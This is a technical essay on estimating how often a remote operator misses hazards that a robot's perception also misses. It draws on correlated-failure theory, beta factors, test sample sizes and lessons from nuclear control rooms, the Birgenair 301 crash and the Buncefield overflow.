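Wrong answers can also affect the robot after the call has ended. Motional says path plans reviewed by its agents can become "high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for assistance. If an agent approves a path because a hazard wasn't visible in the video, and nobody corrects the record, the software may learn that such scenes are safe. It would then be less likely to ask for help in a similar scene.

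## Calculating and testing how much protection the operator adds

To calculate how many perception failures go uncorrected, a company needs to know c, the operator's conditional miss rate. As the first section's example of a dirty shared sensor showed, multiplying the robot's miss rate by the operator's miss rate on ordinary street scenes gives the correct result only if operators do as well on the hazards the robot missed as on all the others.

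### Multiplying two failure rates

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) of Intel multiplies failure rates for an automated vehicle with two sensing subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Weast puts the probability that a human driver causes an injury accident in an hour of driving at 2 in 100,000. If each subsystem failed that often and their failures were independent, the probability of both failing in the same hour would be 4 in 10 billion, which is 50,000 times lower than the human driver's.

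The method also greatly reduces the driving needed for testing. Weast's goal is at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, which he considers infeasible to demonstrate by driving. He calculates that two independent subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours. He estimates that 100 vehicles could test each subsystem to the 10,000-hour level in a few months.

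Weast's design is sensible. He points out that mud on the front camera could disable a single channel that needs every sensor, and cameras and lidar often do fail for different reasons. But separate hardware doesn't make failures statistically independent. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and both can miss clear glass. If one in 100 of each subsystem's failures had a cause that also disabled the other, the two would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as Weast calculates. The design would meet his goal only if shared causes accounted for fewer than one in 1,000 failures.

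The result also depends on how long a failure lasts. Multiplying hourly probabilities counts two failures as simultaneous if they occur in the same hour. At the same failure rates, there would be one joint failure in about 3 billion hours if every failure lasted only a minute, and one in about 5 million hours if every failure lasted a ten-hour working day, as mud on a lens might.

A remote operator who watches the robot's own video has a weaker claim to independence than Weast's subsystems, which at least use different sensors.

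### Where the covariance comes from

Long before robotaxis existed, reliability engineers worked out why multiplying the failure probabilities of two components can give the wrong answer. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, only one of which has to start. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, all such pumps fail in one environment out of ten and none fail in the rest. The pair then fails one time in ten, as often as a single pump, whereas independent pumps would both fail one time in 100.

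Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a similar model for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others for any team to handle. Littlewood's example is an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, compared with level flight in calm air. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x. For two separately written programs:

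probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance can't be negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so inputs that are hard for one program may be easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative, in which case two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Hoping that people and software will cover for each other's weaknesses amounts to hoping for a negative covariance. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance is more likely to be positive in practice, but even then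 Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this mathematics to a person working with a machine. Theirs is the probability model behind the mammography experiments described earlier. For a robot, let m(x) be the probability that its perception misses the hazard in case x, and h(x) the probability that the operator misses it. If neither affects the other's answer, both miss that particular hazard with probability m(x)h(x). Averaging over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

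probability that both miss = (average of m) × (average of h) + covariance of m and h

The covariance is positive if cases that are harder than average for the robot also tend to be harder than average for the operator. Mud on a shared lens, for example, raises both m and h.

### An example with two kinds of scene

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of scenes are ordinary and 1 per cent are degraded by mud, glare or fog. Each scene contains one hazard, and every scene reaches the operator.

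| | Ordinary scenes | Degraded scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Machine misses | 0.1% | 50% | 0.599% |
| Operator misses | 2% | 60% | 2.58% |
| Both miss | 0.002% | 30% | 0.302% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates predicts that the machine and the operator will both miss about 1.5 hazards in 10,000. The true figure is 30.2, nearly 20 times as many, and the covariance accounts for the other 28.7. The operator's conditional miss rate, for hazards that the machine has already missed, is 0.302 per cent divided by 0.599 per cent, or about 50 per cent, compared with fewer than 3 per cent for all hazards.

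With two kinds of scene, the covariance is the product of the share of ordinary scenes, the share of degraded scenes, the gap between the machine's two miss rates and the gap between the operator's two. Here that is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.499 × 0.58, or about 0.0029. If either gap were zero, the covariance would be zero.

Suppose the company gives the operator a separate view, which cuts the operator's miss rate in degraded scenes from 60 to 5 per cent. The machine performs no better than before, but only 2.7 hazards in 10,000 are now missed by both the machine and the operator, and the conditional miss rate falls to 4.5 per cent.

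Suppose the company instead spends the money on training, and halves the operator's misses in ordinary scenes from 2 to 1 per cent. The number of hazards that both the robot and the operator miss hardly changes, falling from 30.2 to 30.1 in 10,000. But the operator's average miss rate falls to 1.59 per cent, below the 2.03 per cent achieved with the separate view, so a manager who compared the two options by that average would choose the training.

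The share of degraded scenes matters just as much, and it can change with the season. If winter doubles it to 2 per cent, the number that both miss also doubles, to about 60 in 10,000, even though the robot and the operator perform as before in each kind of scene.

### When the operator sees the machine's output

The covariance formula holds only if the machine's answer in a given case doesn't affect the operator's. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this was true of mammography. Readers are supposed to examine the films before looking at the program's marks, but nothing in a clinic forces them to. They may also judge an abnormality differently depending on whether they or the program found it. And noticing something and deciding what it is may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, so researchers can't easily measure them separately.

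They therefore preferred a formula that allows the machine to influence the person in any way:

P(operator misses) = P(operator misses | machine detects) × P(machine detects) + P(operator misses | machine misses) × P(machine misses)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(operator misses | machine misses) is the conditional miss rate, and multiplying it by the machine's miss rate gives the probability that both miss. This multiplication is always valid because the conditional miss rate includes every reason the operator might miss the child, whether mud, a wrong label or a question about a scooter.

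In the example with two kinds of scene, the operator misses 2.3 per cent of the hazards that the machine detects and 50 per cent of those it misses. The whole gap comes from mixing easy and difficult scenes, since the machine's output has no influence on the operator in this example. Strigini and colleagues warn against taking such a gap as proof that the output misleads the operator, and add that telling the two explanations apart may take larger trials or may not be feasible at all. Hiding the overlays would help only if the output were misleading the operator.

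They also show how the mix of cases changes the results. In their invented example, 20 per cent of the cancers in a trial are difficult, compared with only 10 per cent in ordinary use.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Program misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, if the program misses | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses, if the program detects | 14% | 40% |

These figures put the reader's conditional miss rate at about 61 per cent in the trial but 46 per cent in ordinary use, although neither the reader nor the program has changed. In the same way, a robot company could underestimate how much protection its operators add if it films its test scenes on the foggiest days, or overestimate it if it films only in summer.

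Strigini and colleagues then consider making the program ten times less likely to miss one kind of cancer. If the improvement applies to the easy cancers, which are nine times as common, the readers' overall miss rate in ordinary use falls only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. If it applies to the difficult ones, the rate falls to 17.1 per cent, because those are the cancers on which readers do much worse when the program fails.

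These overall rates include cancers that the program marked and the reader dismissed, because the reader makes the final decision. They are a good model for a remote driver whose vehicle carries out every command without checking it. If a robot always stops for what it has detected, a hazard counts as missed only when both the robot and the operator miss it.

### The beta factor

Some engineers may prefer an established method. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows for common-cause failures with a single number called the beta factor. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines it as the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause:

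β = rate of common-cause failures / total failure rate

If two identical sensors each fail once in 1,000 demands and β is 5 per cent, a shared cause makes both fail once in 20,000 demands. Both fail independently only about once in a million demands.

Engineers rarely see enough failures to measure β, so the standard provides a checklist. The 2010 edition has 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). The answers earn points, and a higher total gives a lower β. In an IEC draft of the method (1997), using sensors that work on different physical principles earns 7.5 points, and a total below 45 gives a β of 10 per cent. The lowest value available for sensors is 1 per cent, but Weast's goal would need less than 0.1 per cent.

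β looks like a conditional miss rate, since it is the probability that a shared cause is responsible, given that a component has failed. But it is a poor fit for a camera system and a person, partly because the model treats the components as interchangeable. In the example with two kinds of scene, the hazards that both miss make up 50 per cent of the machine's misses but only 12 per cent of the operator's, so no single β describes the pair. The model also assumes that a shared cause always makes every component fail. Mud doesn't do that. In the example's degraded scenes, the operator still notices 40 per cent of the hazards.

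The checklist also covers only part of the problem. The IEC draft limits it to hardware and warns against using it for failure rates that include software. In the IEC's 2010 edition, the title of the relevant annex still refers to hardware-related failures. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems. Govardhan Rao and colleagues propose 33 more questions, many about human factors that the standard's checklist omits.

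The model doesn't cover a wrong label that misleads the operator. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a study of six Norwegian oil and gas facilities, uses the term "cascading failure" for a failure that spreads from one component to another. The study excludes such failures because they don't fit easily into common-cause models.

Even for similar components in industrial plants, estimates of β are uncertain. SINTEF reviewed 346 level transmitters and found that 54 had dangerous failures that automatic checks hadn't detected. Thirteen of these belonged to three common-cause events. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent, but two other recognised formulas give 13 and 18 per cent for the same data. All three are above the standard's maximum of 10 per cent, which SINTEF says may be too low for some facilities and several types of component. In the example of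 the robot and its operator, a β of 10 per cent would predict about 6 joint misses in 10,000, a fifth of the true number.

Littlewood also questions the common engineering practice of keeping β fixed when a component improves. The improvements may remove mostly failures that were not shared, which would raise the shared proportion, as happened in the earlier example of developers fixing software errors.

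The checklist is still a useful reminder of what two safety layers can have in common. Its questions about separate cables, different designers and staggered maintenance apply to robots too, even if the percentage it produces does not.

### Testing the robot and the operator on the same cases

A better way to find the conditional miss rate is to give the robot and its operators the same faulty pictures and record what each misses. The test starts with a list of everything both depend on between the scene and the operator's answer. For a delivery robot, that includes the weather, the lens, the camera, its power supply, its clock, its calibration file and the software that prepares each frame before the signal splits. The list also includes people, such as SINTEF's example of one worker who calibrates all the level transmitters on a vessel. Similarly, a technician who sets up every camera in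 a fleet could repeat one mistake on all of them.

The safety calculation should explicitly include any component that both layers share. Rausand describes two pressure sensors connected to a pipe through the same small opening, or tap. If solids block the tap, neither sensor detects high pressure, so the analyst includes the blocked tap as a separate event that disables both. A dirty lens shared by the robot and its operator should be treated the same way, because a general allowance for common causes doesn't require anyone to estimate how often the lens gets dirty.

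A second list should contain the places where the robot's output reaches the operator, such as the overlays, the choice of camera and the wording of the question. These can raise the conditional miss rate even though they aren't shared causes.

The testers then inject each fault before the signal splits, so that it reaches both the robot's perception and the operator. They can put mud on a lens or alter recorded video, and they should vary the severity. They should also test frozen frames and hazards outside the cameras' view. Using recordings and dummies is safer than testing around a child on a live street.

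The robot's real software has to process the faulty pictures and produce the overlays and questions from them. If the testers instead add the boxes using the correct labels, the operator will see a box around a child whom the robot would have missed, and the test will measure how well operators notice hazards that the display points out.

Operators should meet the test cases among their normal requests, with the usual time pressure and without knowing which ones are tests. Most of the requests should contain no missed hazard, because operators who expect a hidden child in every clip will search harder than usual. In a cancer screening programme, fewer than 1 per cent of the women have cancer, and Strigini and colleagues warn that a trial with a much higher proportion may change how readers behave.

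Before the test, the company also has to decide what counts as a miss. An operator who approves a path through the hazard has missed it, even if they say later that they saw something odd. "I can't tell" counts as a catch only if the robot then stays where it is. The company should report unnecessary refusals too, because an operator who rejected every path would be useless despite having a conditional miss rate of zero.

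Each case has one of four outcomes. For a million hazards in the example with two kinds of scene, the expected counts are:

| | Operator misses | Operator notices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine misses | 3,020 | 2,970 | 5,990 |
| Machine detects | 22,780 | 971,230 | 994,010 |

The conditional miss rate uses only the top row. The bottom row shows how the operator does when the machine is right, which matters for remote driving. Testing the robot and the operators on different sets of pictures would give the totals for each but not the 3,020, which can't be calculated from the totals alone.

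### How many cases are enough

Suppose operators see n cases that the machine has missed, and miss none of them. If their true conditional miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When that probability is below 5 per cent, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p. Showing that the rate is below 10 per cent takes 29 cases, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 cases.

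| Conditional miss rate below | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to choose the number of cases and the number of misses it will allow before testing starts. If it repeats a 29-case test until the operators get a clean result, that result no longer gives 95 per cent confidence. Even good operators, with a true conditional miss rate of 2 per cent, have only a 56 per cent chance of getting through 29 cases without a miss, so a company that is confident in its operators may want a longer test that allows a few misses.

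Every test case must be a hazard that the machine missed. If the company in the example tested its operators on 29 hazards chosen at random, the operators would have a 47 per cent chance of missing none, even though they miss half of the hazards that the machine misses.

The cases must also be independent. Twenty-nine frames from one drive with a muddy lens amount to little more than one case. Showing the same clip to 29 operators measures how hard that clip is, and a test of one operator on 29 clips reveals little about other operators. Littlewood describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, in which several faults were common to many versions. A system built from three of the versions could do well or badly depending on which three the builder picked. A robot's protection likewise depends on which operator responds, so the test should include many different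 scenes and operators.

Finally, the test cases must represent the machine's real misses. At the example's miss rate of 0.599 per cent, a company would need about 4,800 naturally occurring hazards to find 29 misses, and about 50,000 to find 299. Injecting faults produces misses much faster, but the testers then choose the mix of scenes. In the example, degraded scenes cause 83 per cent of the machine's misses, so a representative set of 29 would have about 24 degraded scenes and five ordinary ones.

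If nobody knows the real mix of faults, the company can test each fault separately and claim only the worst result, but this takes more cases. With 29 cases for each of ten faults, each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so all ten might hold only about 60 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten together, the company needs 51 clean cases for each fault, or 510 in total.

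### Wording the claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If operators miss no hazards in a test of 29 representative cases, the safety case could include the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that when perception has missed a hazard and the case reaches an operator, the operator also misses it less than 10 per cent of the time. The claim should name the software version, the display, the operators' training, and the places and weather that the test cases represent.

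With such a claim, the company can credit the operator with at most a tenfold reduction in the misses that reach them. If perception misses 0.6 per cent of hazards and the robot refers every case to the operator, the company may say that fewer than 6 hazards in 10,000 get past both. Perception's miss rate is also an estimate, so it needs an upper limit too. If each limit has 95 per cent confidence, their product is guaranteed to hold with only 90 per cent confidence. The company must also give the operator no credit for failures that the robot never reports.

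The operator should get no credit for catching misses caused by untested faults either. Littlewood argues that when engineers can't measure what redundancy has achieved, a safety-critical claim should rest only on conservative assumptions. Suppose the tested faults cause 90 per cent of perception's misses, and the operator's conditional miss rate for them is below 10 per cent. If engineers assume that the operator misses everything in the untested tenth, the upper limit on the operator's overall conditional miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 19 per cent. Field records of operators' interventions can help show which faults are missing from the tested list, though they leave out hazards that nobody noticed.

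The test doesn't justify calling the operator independent. Twenty-nine cases without a miss can't rule out a conditional miss rate just below 10 per cent. If operators miss 2.6 per cent of hazards in general, that rate would be nearly four times as high.

An operator can be useful without being independent of the machine. With the separate view in the example, 2.7 hazards in 10,000 get past both the machine and the operator. Multiplying their average miss rates predicts only 1.2, so their misses are still dependent, but an operator who catches more than 95 per cent of the machine's misses is a very good backup.

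Littlewood complains that software engineers used "independent" loosely, as if teams that worked independently would produce programs that fail independently. Calling a remote operator independent can cause the same confusion. An operator may work for a different company in a different country and make every decision alone, but still see the scene through the robot's dirty lens. A safety case that describes the operator as independent should specify what is separate, such as the staff, the software or the cameras, and include the measured conditional miss rate.

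That rate can also change because operators start to behave differently. Strigini and colleagues expect their model to work for small changes to a system, but warn that larger ones may change how people behave. After a new overlay or a major perception update, the company would need to repeat at least part of the test before relying on the old figure.

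## Separate instruments for human backups in nuclear plants, aircraft and fuel depots

Nuclear plants and airliners relied on human backups long before anyone had to test the remote operators of robots. Their regulators set conditions for both the person and the person's instruments, because the person often can't see the process directly. A reactor operator can't look into the core, and a pilot flying at night over the sea can't see how fast the air is passing the wings.

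### Diverse displays in nuclear control rooms

A reactor's protection system has several duplicate channels, so one broken part doesn't prevent a shutdown. Duplication is less reassuring when the channels are computerized, because they may all run the same software and contain the same mistake. If the control room's screens also depend on that software, operators may see normal readings while the automatic protection fails.

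The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy on this problem in 1993. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* required a plant's designers to analyse each possible common-mode failure (an older name for a common-cause failure) together with each event in the plant's accident analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a second means of protection and documented reasons to believe that the same failure was unlikely to disable both.

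The policy also required that control room operators have displays and controls for starting critical safety functions by hand and for monitoring the conditions that support them. The displays and controls had to be "independent and diverse from the safety computer system". In most of today's reactors, the critical functions include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and keeping the containment building sealed.

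The Commission was more flexible about how to build the displays. It dropped its staff's demand that the displays be "safety grade", which would have held them to the quality standards for equipment that protects the reactor. It also let the need for hardwired connections be decided case by case.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let applicants use risk calculations to justify how much diversity a plant needs, even if that meant no diverse automatic backup. The Commission agreed, with edits, in May 2023, and Veil (2023) issued the new text to NRC staff that July in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

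| | 1993 policy | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse second means of protection | Mandatory if a common failure could disable a safety function | Mandatory if the failure is a significant risk and the applicant hasn't shown that other measures are adequate |
| Displays and controls for manual backup | Independent of the safety computers and diverse from them | The same, for critical functions identified with the help of risk information |
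| Alternative to those displays | None offered | A different approach, if the plant is as safe overall |
| Hardwired connections | Not mandatory | Not mandatory |

Independent displays are therefore still the normal requirement, although an applicant can now argue for something else.

NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives the agency's reviewers guidance on applying the policy, but applicants may justify other methods. A plant can count on an operator's manual action if the operator has enough time and a human factors evaluation has shown that the action is feasible and reliable. The displays and controls must be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the automatic system and must work under the conditions of the accident. The guidance also recommends connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment that the fault could affect. A remote operator's stop command would not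 meet this recommendation if it had to pass through the robot's crashed driving computer, even if the operator had a good view.

One example in the guidance closely resembles a shared perception failure. A plant replaces its analogue alarm panels with digital ones, and a fault in the new panels leaves the automatic protection working but makes the operators' own tasks harder. The analyst can either assume that the operators always fail or calculate a new probability of human error and justify it, for instance by showing that other indicators would still reveal the plant's condition.

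Robot companies could adopt the same default. For each fault that affects both the robot's perception and the operator's display, the company would assume in its safety calculation that the operator misses the hazard, unless it can identify something else that would reveal it. If mud blocked the only forward camera, the company would not count the operator as a safeguard. If a clean side camera also showed the path and the operator had its feed open, the company could test how much that view helps.

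Whether a display counts as diverse depends on the fault. Branch Technical Position 7-19 covers hidden design defects in software and hardware, and leaves single random failures to other guidance. If a defect makes perception software label a crouching child as a bin, unmarked video may well be diverse from the software, because the video doesn't use the label. But the video isn't diverse if the fault is mud on the lens, which affects both the video and the software. A company that claims its operators have an independent display should therefore list the faults that would not affect the display.

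### Independent sources in the cockpit

The US certification rule for large aircraft, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Instrument systems* (2024), requires a way to connect the first pilot's main instruments to systems that are independent of those serving the other crew stations. After any single failure, or any combination of failures that the manufacturer hasn't shown to be extremely improbable, the pilots must still have one display of essential flight information without taking any action. This information includes attitude (the aircraft's pitch and bank), direction, airspeed and altitude. The rule also restricts what other equipment can connect to these systems, so that a fault in an optional device doesn't disable a required instrument.

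The operating rule reproduced by CustomsMobile also requires some airliners to carry a third attitude indicator in addition to the two at the pilots' stations. AviationPros' *Broken Instruments, Can It Fly?* explains that the third indicator needs a power source independent of the aircraft's electrical generating system. Otherwise, a failure of that system could disable all three indicators.

These provisions ensure that the cockpit still has a working display after a failure, but they aren't enough for the pilots to work out which display is right when two disagree.

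### Birgenair flight 301

On 6 February 1996, a Boeing 757 operated by the Turkish airline Birgenair took off at night from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic, bound for Germany. It crashed into the Atlantic about five minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

An aircraft measures its airspeed with a pitot tube, which faces forward and senses the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer compares this with the static pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air, and displays a higher speed when the difference is larger. The Dominican investigators concluded in JIAA's *Final Aviation Accident Report* that something had blocked the captain's tube, probably mud or debris from an insect. They never recovered the tube to confirm this, but the aircraft had been on the ground for about 20 days, and they believed that nobody had covered the tubes.

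The blocked tube held air at roughly ground-level pressure while the pressure outside fell, so the speed shown to the captain rose as the aircraft climbed. At 6,700 feet, the outside pressure is normally about 22 kilopascals lower than at sea level. An airspeed indicator would display that difference as roughly 355 knots, whatever the aircraft's actual speed. The flight recorder, which took its airspeed from the captain's system, showed 352 knots at about that height.

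The captain noticed during the takeoff run that his airspeed indicator wasn't working. Procedure called for him to stop, but he carried on and asked the first officer to read out the speeds. Soon after takeoff he remarked that it had begun to operate, but it was only responding to altitude.

He then switched on the autopilot. According to *Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the autopilot's climb mode used the captain's airspeed source. That mode keeps engine thrust fixed and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Because the false speed kept rising, the autopilot kept raising the nose, and the aircraft slowed towards a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

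The first officer's indicator was working correctly. When he reported that it read 200 knots and was falling, the captain's read 327. The captain replied that both were wrong. The two men then agreed that the standby indicator in the centre of the panel was right, but neither flew by it. The captain could also have switched his display to the first officer's source. JIAA counted five speed indications in the cockpit, two of which showed ground speed. None of the three pilots suggested comparing them properly.

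An overspeed warning then sounded, driven by the captain's faulty source. His display, the autopilot's behaviour and the warning all agreed because all three depended on one blocked tube. The aircraft's speed over the ground was only 199 knots. The captain had someone pull a circuit breaker to silence the warning. Twenty-four seconds after the overspeed warning began, the control column started to shake, which warns of a stall. This warning was correct and came from separate vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. The crew didn't carry out the recovery procedure.

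JIAA named the crew's failure to recognise the stall warning and recover as the probable cause, and the blocked tube as a contributing factor. The Los Angeles Times article *Pilots Are Cited in Dominican Crash* reported the NTSB's view that the captain could have corrected the problem by switching to a backup indicator. That is true, but JIAA also noted that the aircraft had no alert for a false airspeed and its manual lacked a detailed checklist. Boeing later added a checklist for unreliable airspeed and an "IAS DISAGREE" message for conflicting indicated airspeeds.

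Remote operators with two views need similar help. If a second camera shows a child and the main one doesn't, the display should highlight the conflict, and the operator should have a clear instruction to keep the robot where it is until someone has explained the difference. Operators also need to know which displays share a source. A clear video, an empty 3D graphic and a green "path clear" symbol may look like three pieces of evidence even though they all come from the same front camera.

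The operator may also know which source is right while the machine keeps using the wrong one. According to the FAA, another 757 captain noticed a strange airspeed while taking off from Accra, Ghana, in 2009 and switched his display to the alternate source. The autopilot still behaved erratically after takeoff, but the crew returned and landed safely. Switching the display may not have switched the autopilot's source. Similarly, giving a robot's operator a separate view of a child protects the child only if the robot stays still when the operator refuses to let it move.

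In an accident in Peru in October 1996, an air traffic controller was in almost the position of a remote operator. AeroPeru flight 603, also a 757, took off with tape over static ports, the openings through which an aircraft measures the surrounding air pressure, and its crew saw false speeds and altitudes. They asked the controller for their altitude, and he read it from his screen. Although he was on the ground with separate equipment, the number came from the aircraft's own transponder, which was broadcasting the same false altitude, so he could only confirm the mistake.

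### The Buncefield overflow

A stuck gauge can mislead people for hours. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. According to the official investigators' timings, reported in Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), the level reading stopped changing at about 3 a.m., though the tank kept filling and should have been full by 5.20 a.m. Petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, so nearly 1,300 cubic metres entered the tank between those times. The petrol overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded shortly after 6 a.m., injuring 43 people but killing nobody.

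The control diagram in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) shows that the gauge fed both the display and its alarms. A high-level alarm did not sound because the gauge was still showing the lower level from 3 a.m. For this reason, process engineers commonly don't count an alarm as a safeguard if it relies on the sensor that failed.

The tank also had a high-level switch, independent of the gauge, that was meant to stop filling automatically if the level rose too far, but it wasn't working either. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes how staff tested such switches by raising a lever or plate on top to simulate a high level. The official investigation found that the Buncefield switch needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position after a test. The people who installed and operated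 the switch didn't understand what the padlock was for, so it was left off and the switch remained disabled after a test.

Staff knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck intermittently before, according to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*, and Elliott counts 14 faults in three months. The gauge and the switch were physically separate, but poor maintenance had undermined both. COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of major-hazard sites, lists both among the root causes of the spill. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

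A company that operates robots remotely should therefore count the sensors behind its displays and alarms, not the displays and alarms themselves. It should also test each backup from the sensor through to the robot's response, because a backup that isn't used day to day can be broken for months before anyone notices. After the test, it should check that the backup is working again. If a technician covers a spare camera to see whether an alert appears, someone has to confirm afterwards that the cover is off and the picture is live.

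Buncefield's investigators also recommended independent, automatic overfill prevention that doesn't rely on someone responding to an alarm, according to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*. The best robot equivalent is probably a bumper switch that stops the motors on contact. It protects against only one kind of mistake, and acts late, but it works whatever the operator believes about the picture.

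### One number and an open street

The level in a tank is a single number, so software can raise an alarm when two gauges differ by more than a set amount. Two cameras show different pictures of a street even when both are working, because a bollard may hide a child from one but not the other. Software could compare the cameras' detections instead, but that doesn't help when both miss the child. An alert like Boeing's is therefore harder to build for a robot and would probably give more false alarms.

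A nuclear applicant also has to list the minimum displays and controls that operators need for the critical safety functions. A robot company can list what an operator must be able to see for each kind of request, even though nobody can list everything that might matter on a street. To approve a path around a scooter, the operator needs to see the whole path and the places from which someone could step into it. To answer a question about a school bus, they need to see its lights, its stop arms and the pavement where children may be waiting. If the available cameras don't show these things, the request shouldn't go to that operator in that form.

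In other ways the comparison makes shared cameras look worse than they are. A stuck tank gauge shows an ordinary number. To notice the fault at Buncefield, someone would have had to compare the reading with the amount of petrol arriving, and the official account lists control of incoming fuel among the wider causes. A camera picture gives a person much more to check, so an operator who shares a camera with the robot can often notice faults such as mud, glare or a badly tilted camera.

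That advantage disappears when the faulty picture looks normal. A frozen frame of clear pavement is misleading in much the same way as the stuck gauge, since both show an earlier state that looked safe. Separate instruments are most useful against faults like this and blind spots.

The time available differs too. At Buncefield, more than two hours passed between the gauge sticking and the tank filling up. On the Birgenair flight, the stall warning began less than three and a half minutes after the captain said on the runway that his airspeed indicator wasn't working, and 84 seconds after he said in the air that something was wrong. A remote assistance exchange may last only seconds, but a robot that has already stopped can usually wait, and the operator can refuse without first working out which of two conflicting views is right. A pilot can't stop in mid-air to investigate. The remote driver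 of a moving vehicle is between these two cases, able to brake but perhaps without much time to do so.

A delivery robot at walking pace can also do far less damage than a reactor, so nuclear requirements might be excessive for it. The NRC scales its own requirements to the risk. Under its current guidance, a common-cause failure isn't a significant risk if it raises the annual chance of core damage by less than one in a million and the annual chance of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in 10 million.

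A robot company that borrows this approach has to calculate the risk for its whole fleet, because many robots can have the same weakness. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each request help ten times a day, a shared fault that leads to a dangerous approval once in a million requests would cause one about every 33 days.

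## Giving the operator a view that does not depend on the robot's sensors

A remote operator may have no other view when the robot's camera is blocked, whereas a pilot with a blocked pitot tube can check an airspeed indicator connected to a different tube. Companies could provide a second view in ways ranging from a spare camera on the robot to a person standing next to it. A view from farther away generally shares fewer faults with the robot but is harder to provide on an ordinary street.

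### A second camera on the robot

The least independent option is a second camera on the robot that only the operator uses. If mud covers the front lens, the second lens may still show the crouching child. The second camera needs its own power supply, so that a blown fuse doesn't disable both cameras, and its own video encoder, which can still send live video if the robot's main computer keeps repeating an old frame. A separate modem, preferably on a different mobile network, protects against a lost connection.

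Some research vehicles separate a few of these parts. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field study of remote driving with 18 participants, a wireless link carried the video and a separate radio controller sent the driving commands. But the researchers had positioned the vehicle's sensors mainly for autonomous navigation and adapted the operator's display to them. The three cameras were only 60 centimetres above the ground, and each covered about 84 degrees with 960 pixels. At that resolution, a crouching child 40 metres away would be about 10 pixels high.

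The modified Kia in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) had a wide-angle camera for teleoperation and a 5G smartphone for its connection. However, one onboard computer ran both autonomous and teleoperated driving. If that computer crashed, it could stop the driving software and cut off the remote driver at the same time, even if the software never used the teleoperation camera.

The position of the second camera matters as much as its wiring. Two cameras side by side on a bumper face the same sun, catch the same splashes and move together when something knocks the bumper. If half the splashes that cover the main lens also cover the second, the second camera only halves how often mud blocks the operator's view. A camera on a short mast would stay cleaner and might see over a parked scooter, but it would sway and be easier to vandalise.

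Some causes of shared failure remain wherever the operator's camera is mounted on the robot. It can't see a child behind a parked van, and clear glass or a dark coat at night is hard to see with any ordinary camera. Two cameras of the same model may also freeze after the same faulty software update, which is a reason to buy them from different suppliers.

Engineers may reasonably object to keeping a good camera from the robot's perception software, which might have detected the child with it. Suppose the second camera's signal splits at the camera, with one cable to the perception computer and another to the operator's encoder. When mud covers the front lens, both the robot and the operator still have a clean view. The second camera is now a shared sensor, but mud has to cover both lenses to hide the child from both the robot and the operator. Reserving the camera for the operator is worthwhile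 mainly if connecting it to the perception computer could let a fault in that computer interrupt the operator's video.

The replies to Senator Markey describe what remote staff see, but not how each camera connects to the driving software, so they don't show whether any company reserves a camera for its operators. Published research designs often rely on the vehicle's own sensors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a control centre that monitors vehicles through camera images and lidar data. Aniculaesei and colleagues built an earlier centre for parcel delivery that used the same kinds of data.

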